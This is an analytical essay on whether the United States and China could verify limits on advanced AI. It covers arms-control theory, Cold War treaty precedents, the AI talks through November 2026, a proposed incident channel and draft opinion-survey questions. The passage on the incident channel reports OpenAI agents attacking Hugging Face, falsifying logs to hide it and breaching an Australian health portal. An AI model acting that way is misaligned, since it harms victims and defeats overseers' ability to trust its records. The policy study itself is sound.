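A country can have good reason to refuse inspectors even if it accepts that its rival needs proof. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under any arms agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or get ahead. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the countries make no deal even if both would be better off with one.

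The first requirement depends on how quickly cheating could succeed. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a country to keep its promise is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret attempt to get the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the reward the cheater loses when the deal collapses, *G* is the cheater's gain from getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. With invented values of *S* = 5, *G* = 20, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.2, τ has to be at least 50 percent. If technical progress raises λ to 0.25, τ has to be at least 73 percent. Faster AI development would therefore require closer monitoring, which makes the second requirement harder to meet.

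Iraq shows what can happen when a state cannot both prove its compliance and protect its secrets. Its government had no weapons of mass destruction after the mid-1990s, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003. If a Chinese laboratory turned away foreign inspectors, that would not prove it was cheating.

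Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in generally secretive states. Inspectors learn little extra in a country where newspapers already report on the economy and the army, and private firms own the sites. In a closed state, the same visit may reveal corruption, dissent or military weakness. This suggests that Chinese secrecy could also harm cooperation by making each inspection riskier for China. Private companies run most of the leading Chinese AI laboratories, which should reduce the risk somewhat, but the armed forces can also use the companies' models.

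American companies have the same difficulty. A Chinese inspector with access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's computers might be able to steal model weights worth many billions of dollars. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm and be monitored.

### How secretive rivals reached agreements

The Cold War is strong evidence that countries can cooperate without first becoming open. The Soviet Union was more closed than China is today, and it signed several arms agreements with the United States. These agreements mostly limited weapons that each side could count from outside the other's territory. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964. The later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded without requiring either side to admit inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, they succeeded because satellites had become good enough to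 count missiles in fixed silos.

Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other powers could limit large warships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch. They never managed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers.

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the missiles it banned were small and moved around on trucks. The American government first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but decided the risk was too great when its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The negotiators settled for limited inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the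 design of permitted missiles. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but accepted this because small violations would not have changed the balance of power.

Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about what they had to protect, concluding that the army opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's page on her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). If the same is true of AI, an agreement might become possible even if the laboratories don't change how much they publish.

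### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Satellite photos can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are serving a shopping app or training a superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to lose the civilian ones through arms control. This problem is extreme for AI because the chips that a treaty would limit also run much of the modern economy. A finished model is even harder to track than a truck-mounted missile, because anyone with access can copy it.

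*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, is the most detailed study of how to check AI agreements. It divides the task into two parts, confirming that the other country's declared computing work is what it claims to be and confirming that no hidden data centres are doing something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives simple examples of each kind of check. Inspectors could count chips on site, and they could rerun declared work to see whether it gives the same result.

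Baker and colleagues describe six methods that would each provide separate evidence:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A log of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; buyers may not trust the manufacturer |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
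| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Computing that the declaration leaves out | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

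The last three are available now, but secrecy weakens them most. Homeland Security News Wire finds that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and an employee who told foreigners about a secret training run would take an enormous personal risk. Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to evade the three technical methods until engineers make much more progress. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, whereas satellites alone were enough to verify SALT I.

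Sacks is therefore close to the truth about the present. Nobody could now verify a strict limit on Chinese AI development with high confidence, and China could not verify one on American development either. But he was wrong to treat this as a permanent fact about China. The missing tools are mostly engineering projects that governments could pay for, and Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every obstacle they identified. A limit also doesn't have to be perfectly verifiable, as the INF Treaty showed. But countries could tolerate less cheating on a limit on superintelligence than they could on missiles in 1987, because a single hidden violation might be decisive.

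Better tools would still have to pass Coe and Vaynman's second test. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether each country had complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would instead require its technical body to hand over unfiltered declarations, monitoring data and inspection results for independent American and Chinese verification. This would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also make it easier to spy on each side. International nuclear inspectors, by comparison, must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

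Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If better training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with a few hundred chips, most of their checks would miss it.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries make a wider range of promises. It could also reduce the need for general openness, since the technical methods aim to check a model while keeping it secret. A Chinese company could then show, without publishing its weights, data or code, that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, and OpenAI could do the same for Beijing.

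## What have international AI talks with China achieved, and what held them back?

China and the United States have agreed on some general principles about AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious accidents. Neither has publicly accepted a limit on how powerful its systems may become. Participants and close observers mostly blame rivalry, chip controls and domestic politics for the slow progress, and seldom mention secrecy in research. But the two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate anything that would require inspections, so the record can't show how much secrecy would matter if they did.

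| Episode | What was sought | What came of it | Obstacles named at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A shared view of the dangers of frontier AI | A declaration signed by 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Mistrust of China among British politicians |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange on the risks of advanced AI | No joint statement | China's misuse of AI (United States); American restrictions (China) |
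| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Both presidents affirmed it | None in the public statements |
| The gap, to May 2026 | A second round of talks | None held | No official explanation |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (American account) | Agreement to hold a dialogue | The "AI race" story and one-sided American rules (Chinese scholars) |
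| Washington, September 2026 | A way to defuse AI incidents | A dialogue due by November; an incident channel in principle | Trump's reluctance to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Exchanges on testing and human control | A pledge of more cooperation; human involvement in major military operations (American account) | New chip controls; American domestic politics |

### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

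Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The resulting declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. It was easy for governments to sign because it created no duties.

Some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, had opposed inviting China. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met leading companies and agreed to work together on testing models before release. China was not in this group, so nobody found out whether Chinese laboratories would have shared their test results.

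Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over these restrictions, so the meeting could not have settled China's main complaint.

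The choice of officials may also have limited the talks. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while Yang Tao, a diplomat responsible for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. But the Chinese delegation included officials from ministries that make AI policy, so it had some relevant expertise.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

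The American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though outsiders can't check whether either country keeps the promise. The software in a nuclear command centre is among a state's best-guarded secrets. But the United States had already announced a similar policy in 2022, and a leader has little reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The case shows that extreme secrecy doesn't prevent an agreement when each side would do the same thing without one. That is less encouraging for an agreement on superintelligence, because either government might hope to gain from building it first.

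Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. According to AI Safety in China, he wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" and detailed methods for assessing risk, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

### Two years without talks

In August 2024 the US and Chinese governments still planned a second round of the Geneva talks, but it never took place. Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, and the two countries spent much of that year in a trade war. Neither government has officially explained why the AI talks stopped.

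In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. This suggests that politics alone can stop talks. Better information about Chinese laboratories would not have removed that kind of obstacle.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced a government dialogue on AI but gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said it would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by about mid-July, but China had not confirmed that timetable.

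Chinese scholars who wrote about the visit supported talks but set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted an equal exchange of incident reports and testing methods, and objected to an arrangement in which only China had to provide information. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

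### A "super intelligence" dialogue

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House again announced a dialogue, this time called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November and that the two countries would also create a channel for communicating about incidents.

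The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in their English reports that November. So China's agreement to the dialogue is no evidence that Beijing expects AI far more capable than humans, let alone fears it.

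Bessent pressed for the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials just before the summit. His counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Both men have far more authority than the officials who met in Geneva, but they work mainly on economic policy and will need technical staff to turn a promise into a working system.

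Bessent described the plan most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November, released by the Treasury. He expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Either country would also be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving "its models", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

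Chinese readers of Xinhua's English service would have learned less. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) mentions that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but leaves out the testing methods and the alerts. It was a short article about a gala dinner, so the omission may not mean much.

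The same speech included a warning against "illusions" about the differences between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Two months before the speech, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. An official can sincerely want both AI leadership and safety, but Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask which he would choose if safety required the United States to give up its lead.

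### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. According to the Chinese summary cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they pledged more cooperation on AI. They announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue also held its own session that month.

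Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the promise. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

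The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, citing Xinhua, that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military promise would work. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone switched the system on.

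Chip restrictions caused the most open friction. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that divisions within the Trump administration were driving the new limits. If so, a Chinese official can't be sure that a promise from Bessent binds the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), the improved relationship also faces threats from an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington, where Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections.

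In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He thinks early results in farm trade could build trust. This would be slow, but the two countries already know how to trade farm goods.

### Did secrecy hold the talks back?

Secrecy in Chinese research does not appear to have been the main obstacle to the talks. Chinese companies published many of their strongest models in 2025, but this greater openness did not improve the official talks, which were frozen at the time. This is only a rough test, since unreleased systems and accidents stayed hidden throughout.

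Officials also complained about things other than secrecy. In Geneva and again in Shenzhen, China's main objection was to American technology controls. American officials complained about what China does with AI and repeatedly stressed the need to stay ahead. Officials may have private reasons that they don't announce, but if Chinese secrecy had prevented a deal, the United States would have had no reason to avoid saying so. David Sacks, for one, complained openly that China's promises can't be checked.

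His complaint points to the main weakness in this evidence. Negotiators may never have proposed a limit on training because they knew they couldn't verify it. Secrecy would then have kept the most important subject off the agenda before the talks began, and no record of the meetings would show it. Rivalry could have had the same effect. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. According to VOA, he said this was because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that situation, neither side wants a limit, even one that could be verified.

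The exchange on testing methods that Bessent described could help distinguish between the two explanations. A government can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without revealing a particular model's scores. If the two countries share their methods freely but stop when asked for results, secrecy is a real barrier. If a new chip rule prevents them from meeting at all, secrecy is not the first problem to solve.

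### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is the only agreement so far that depends directly on hidden information. It is meant to keep a government from mistaking another country's malfunctioning AI for an attack. A 1971 agreement set a Cold War precedent by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. But unlike a nuclear accident, which is hard for its owner to miss, an AI system can do damage abroad before its developer notices.

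Governments first need to hear about incidents from their own companies. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has reporting duties, but they were not designed for warning a foreign government. In the United States, California has required large developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The federal government would need to receive such reports itself, and 15 days is far too slow for a message meant to prevent retaliation.

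Even a strict duty to report doesn't help until the company knows about the incident. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the American government could have truthfully denied any knowledge of the attack for a week while Chinese investigators found American software in the bank's systems. According to the Reuters account cited by VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reporting system that relies on logs would need copies that the agents can't change.

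The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts, which they had not done publicly by mid-November. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the Hugging Face attack, but Chan's might not, depending on how serious officials judged the damage to be. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal, which a trigger limited to the two countries would not cover.

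The threshold for alerting the other government can be too low as well as too high. As an invented example, suppose companies in each country report 1,000 incidents a year, five of which could be mistaken for an attack. If officials forward every report, their counterparts will receive about 19 alerts a week and may stop reading them carefully. If officials wait until an incident has killed someone, the warning will often come after the other government has drawn its own conclusions. A threshold based on whether the other country could notice and misread the event would suit the channel's purpose better than one based on harm alone.

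Open models make it harder to decide which country should give the alert about an incident. Bessent spoke of each country's own models, but a criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and use it against an American company. The model's developer, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, would have no logs of this and might learn of it from the news. The two governments could make the country where the system runs responsible for the alert, but many such systems will run in neither China nor the United States.

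An alert also has to be credible. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. To rule this out, the sender might have to provide technical evidence, such as what the agent had been told to do and which addresses it used. That evidence could reveal a security flaw or how a laboratory runs its tests, though the sender wouldn't have to hand over model weights or training methods. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

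Finally, the channel needs people to respond to alerts. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions, though CnAISDA appeared to have no staff in 2025. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

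A military hotline can fail in a crisis even when the equipment works. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing was angry and refused the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister. An AI channel that technical staff use every month for minor incidents would be more likely to stay in use during a crisis than one that ministers try for the first time when the crisis is already under way.

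### Confidential talks among experts

Experts kept talking while the governments were not, through Track 1.5 talks, which bring officials and outside experts together, and Track 2 talks, which involve only people outside government. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts secretly in Geneva twice in 2023, before any official US-China talks on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, whose output includes a glossary of AI terms.

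Confidentiality probably makes such conversations more honest. A Chinese professor who tells Americans that a state laboratory has poor safeguards could damage his career if a newspaper quoted him. An American engineer who admits that her company missed a dangerous behaviour could help its competitors or expose it to lawsuits. But confidentiality also means that outsiders hear only what participants choose to pass on and can't check it. People who have spent years on a dialogue also have a reason to believe it works.

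The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal with this by keeping the discussion private and publishing a signed statement at the end. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its creators. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, with measures such as registering models and setting tripwires. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could verify.

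It is unclear how much these scientists influenced what governments did later. The incident channel resembles the emergency preparation they proposed in Venice, and Chinese standards now mention AI that copies itself or seeks power. But TC260 had already told companies to be careful with self-copying and deceptive models in February 2024, before the Beijing meeting, so the red lines can't have been the source of that warning. Years of unofficial expert talks about human control of nuclear weapons, the officials' meeting in Geneva, and the American government's existing policy could each have influenced the nuclear statement. Only the people who drafted it could say which did.

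The statements are better evidence of what the signatories believe. But the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously, so agreement among them doesn't mean Chinese and American experts in general would agree.

Some people from these circles have also pushed for official talks. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government dialogue to resume. In February, Fu Ying, the former diplomat who helped to found CnAISDA, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. AI Safety in China reports both appeals. The governments resumed the dialogue in May, though concern about Anthropic's Mythos model may have influenced them more than these appeals did. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos that month as an example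 of how fast the dangers were growing.

### Cooperation beyond Washington

China has worked with other countries on AI even when its relations with the United States were poor. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the scientific evidence and has an advisory panel with members nominated by about 30 countries. Zeng Yi represented China on the panel for the first full edition, in January 2025, and Andrew Yao was a senior adviser. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that China supported the second edition but the United States had declined to back it.

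This kind of cooperation needs little trust because the report relies mainly on published research, but Chinese secrecy still limits it. If Chinese companies publish few safety results, the report will contain mostly evidence about American models, and Chinese officials may find it easier to dismiss as someone else's problem. So far, at least one important Chinese institution has taken the report seriously. The Beijing think tank that wrote about Mythos cited it as evidence that AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue.

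At the United Nations in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States joined a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions were non-binding. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

China has since set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and it was established in 2026. The proposal's emphasis on access to AI for developing countries, as well as common rules, fits Cai's third condition for talks with the United States, that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. By contrast, the Beijing think tank argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world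 towards effective rules.

Three days before Li proposed the organisation, the Trump administration had told American officials, in its AI Action Plan, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. An American government following that plan would have reason to stay out of a Shanghai-based organisation even if every Chinese laboratory published its test results. If Chinese companies share incident reports and test results with the other members, that would be an early sign that the organisation has value for safety, rather than mainly helping those companies sell their models.

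## Which surveys of the public and of researchers are missing?

Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers in mainland China when they expect superintelligence, or asked the Chinese public whether it would support a limit on superintelligence if the United States kept to it too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds public support for limits plausible in countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but describes the data as sparse in most other countries. The paper analyses an agreement that China has signed.

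A government considering such an agreement would want to know four things:

- how many people in China have a settled idea of superintelligence at all
- how likely Chinese researchers think it is, and by what date
- whether they think people could control it
- whether researchers and the public would support a limit if the other side complied

### A poll to build on

Foreign researchers already poll mainland Chinese adults on sensitive subjects. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University run a twice-yearly poll on international relations called China Pulse. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) describes its first full round, in which a China-based company surveyed 2,506 adults from its panel between October 2025 and January 2026. Quotas matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region. The team had tested the questions on 1,428 people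 in summer 2025 to refine the wording.

Seventy-three percent of respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. They also answered questions about using force against Taiwan, and *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) reports the results. The Carter Center had run similar polls before, one with Emory in 2024 (*Sovereignty, Security and U.S.-China Relations*) and one with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in spring 2025 (*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*). The next round of China Pulse included a new question on Iran, according to U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *What China Actually Thinks*, so the organisers can add topics between rounds.

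However, the survey deliberately avoids questions about domestic policy, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war*. It might include a question about a limit on AI that both countries accept, because that concerns relations with the United States, but probably not one about whether the Chinese government could control a superintelligence. In the closest existing result, 68 percent saw a common interest with the United States in technological innovation, a broad category that could include phones or medicine.

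The poll also shows how easily a question's wording can change between rounds. The share who saw the United States as a threat rose from 61 percent in the pilot to 73 percent in the full round. Zeller and colleagues write that they compare the two only where the wording stayed the same, but their endnote prints two slightly different Chinese versions. The introduction changed, and the statement lost one character (了), which hardly affects its meaning. The wording therefore probably explains little of the increase, but a survey meant to track opinion on AI should still use identical wording in every round.

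### Whom to ask, and how to translate

A public survey should cover adults throughout mainland China. An online panel of about 2,500 people is a realistic start, with quotas for education and urban or rural registration in addition to the three quotas China Pulse uses. Interviewing a further 500 people face to face in a few cities and rural counties would show how much the panel differs from other residents of those places.

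A Chinese university should lead the work and have a real say in the questions. Its researchers would notice wording that sounds foreign or official. A licensed survey agency could apply for the approval that foreign-related surveys need. But the university would have more to lose than its foreign partners if a question caused offence, so it might drop the most informative ones. The partners should publish the full list of questions they considered, if the university can safely agree.

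One translator should put the English questions into Chinese, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, should put them back into English. This back-translation catches some changes of meaning. Corvino and Li, for example, translated "transformative AI" as 前沿人工智能, which would come back as "frontier AI". But it would miss the ambiguity of *anquan* (安全), because "safety" would be translated as 安全 and then back as "safety".

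Interviews can find such problems. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on an international survey of AI researchers describes interviews in which test respondents explained aloud what each question meant to them and how they chose an answer. About 30 such interviews in China, with farmers, retirees and delivery drivers as well as students, should expose the worst misunderstandings before the main survey.

Every question should also offer the answer "I have not thought about it". In June 2026, 33 percent of Americans weren't sure whether China or the United States was more advanced in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Even more people probably have no view on superintelligence, which is a more obscure subject. But cautious people can also choose this answer to avoid giving their opinion. If they choose it much more often on questions about the government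 than on equally difficult questions about technology, caution is a likely reason.

To find out who has a settled view, the survey could include a question from AI Impacts about how much thought people have given to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The answers range from "I can't remember thinking about this" to "This has been a particular interest of mine". People may exaggerate how much they have thought, so the survey company should also ask 500 respondents the main questions again two weeks later. Someone who calls human extinction very likely the first time and almost impossible the second probably had no settled view.

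### Three draft questions

Existing survey questions often combine separate beliefs on one scale. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). A person who expects great benefits and great dangers has to answer near the middle, as does someone who expects little of either. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey in which 41 percent of AI scientists and 21 percent of the public saw both high risks and high benefits.

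The first draft question therefore asks about usefulness and regulation separately:

> (a) Have the AI products you used in the past year done you more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each?
>
> (b) Before a Chinese company releases one of its most powerful AI models, should a government body have to test and approve it, or should the company decide for itself?

In Chinese, part (b) should say 测试并批准 (test and approve). The more natural phrase 安全检测 would reintroduce the word *anquan*, which might make respondents think of censorship. Offering two choices also keeps people who agree with everything from skewing the results. Half the sample should answer the same question about a new electric bicycle. If people want the government to approve bicycles just as often, their answers about AI are weak evidence of how they view AI in particular.

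The second question separates loss of control from extinction:

> (a) How likely is it that by 2050 an AI system somewhere in the world will keep running after the people responsible for it have ordered it to stop, with nobody managing to stop it?
>
> (b) How likely is it that AI will cause the death of every human being by 2050?

Part (a) should describe the event and avoid the word 失控. It should also say 一个人工智能系统 (one AI system), because 人工智能 alone can mean the whole technology, and respondents might think they were being asked whether anyone can stop technical progress. The words "nobody manages to stop it" exclude incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in three days. For part (b), 人类灭绝 (human extinction) is better than "a threat to human survival", which people can accept without expecting anyone to die. Part (b) doesn't mention loss of control, so it also covers extinction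 caused by people who use AI to make weapons.

The answer options need narrower ranges at the low end than usual. In an older American survey, whose questions appear in *Appendix B*, the lowest of the seven ranges was "less than 5%". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 4 percent would choose the same range as someone who puts it at one in a million, though only the first has an obvious reason to want a treaty. Adding "less than 1 in 10,000" and "less than 1 in 100" would separate them.

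The third question is about a limit:

> Some scientists have proposed a law that would, for the next ten years, ban anyone in China from building AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. [One of three sentences about the United States.] Would you support or oppose this law?

The Chinese version should describe the technology as 在几乎所有脑力工作上都远远超过人类的人工智能 (AI that far surpasses humans at almost all mental work), because the short name 超级智能 (superintelligence) is ambiguous. It should say "the same law" (同样的法律) in the United States and avoid 对等 (reciprocal), which is a word from official diplomacy and might lead respondents to infer the expected answer. Respondents can also oppose the law more easily if the question names scientists, not the government, as the source.

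*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for banning advanced AI by averaging answers to three questions, about smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines. A person may want to ban sentient machines but have no objection to smarter-than-human AI, so a treaty negotiator would need the three results separately.

### Does it matter whether the United States accepts the limit?

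A computer would randomly give each respondent one of these sentences:

1. The United States has refused to pass the same law.
2. The United States has passed the same law.
3. The United States has passed the same law, and independent checks show that both countries are obeying it.

If support is much higher with the second sentence than with the first, many people's willingness to hold back depends on what Americans do. This would fit Zilan Qian's idea that people embrace AI for fear of being left behind. If support rises only with the third sentence, many people want a limit but don't trust an American promise. If support is equally low with all three, most people want China to build superintelligence whatever the United States does.

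Support could also fall when the United States accepts the law. Most respondents to China Pulse saw the United States as a threat, and some people may suspect a trap in anything it agrees to. Others may conclude that the danger must be serious if even the Americans are worried, which would raise support for a reason unrelated to fairness. The survey could help separate these explanations by also asking whether the United States would keep its word and how dangerous such AI would be.

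The American survey in *Appendix B* included an experiment on an AI arms race with China, but its versions differed by whole paragraphs. One quoted a leaked memo about China's progress, and another quoted Stephen Hawking on the dangers of AI. If respondents had answered the versions differently, it would have been hard to tell which part of the text was responsible. Changing only one sentence between versions makes the cause easier to identify.

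The number of respondents depends on how small a difference the survey has to detect. Suppose 10 percent support the law after reading one sentence and 15 percent after reading another. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of people who must see each version:

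*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

Three versions would need about 2,040 people, fewer than the 2,506 China Pulse surveyed. But the same five-point difference is harder to detect when opinion is evenly divided. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent would take about 1,560 people per version, or nearly 4,700 in all. Divided into three groups, China Pulse's sample could reliably detect a shift of about seven points when opinion is near 50 percent. Heavy weighting would make the survey even less precise.

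That is good enough for a first attempt, because a shift of two or three points would hardly affect a negotiation. Time may be a bigger obstacle to using China Pulse. The median respondent took 16.75 minutes to answer its 50 questions, or about 20 seconds each. A question about an imaginary law takes longer to read, so the organisers would have to drop several others to make room.

### A survey of Chinese AI researchers

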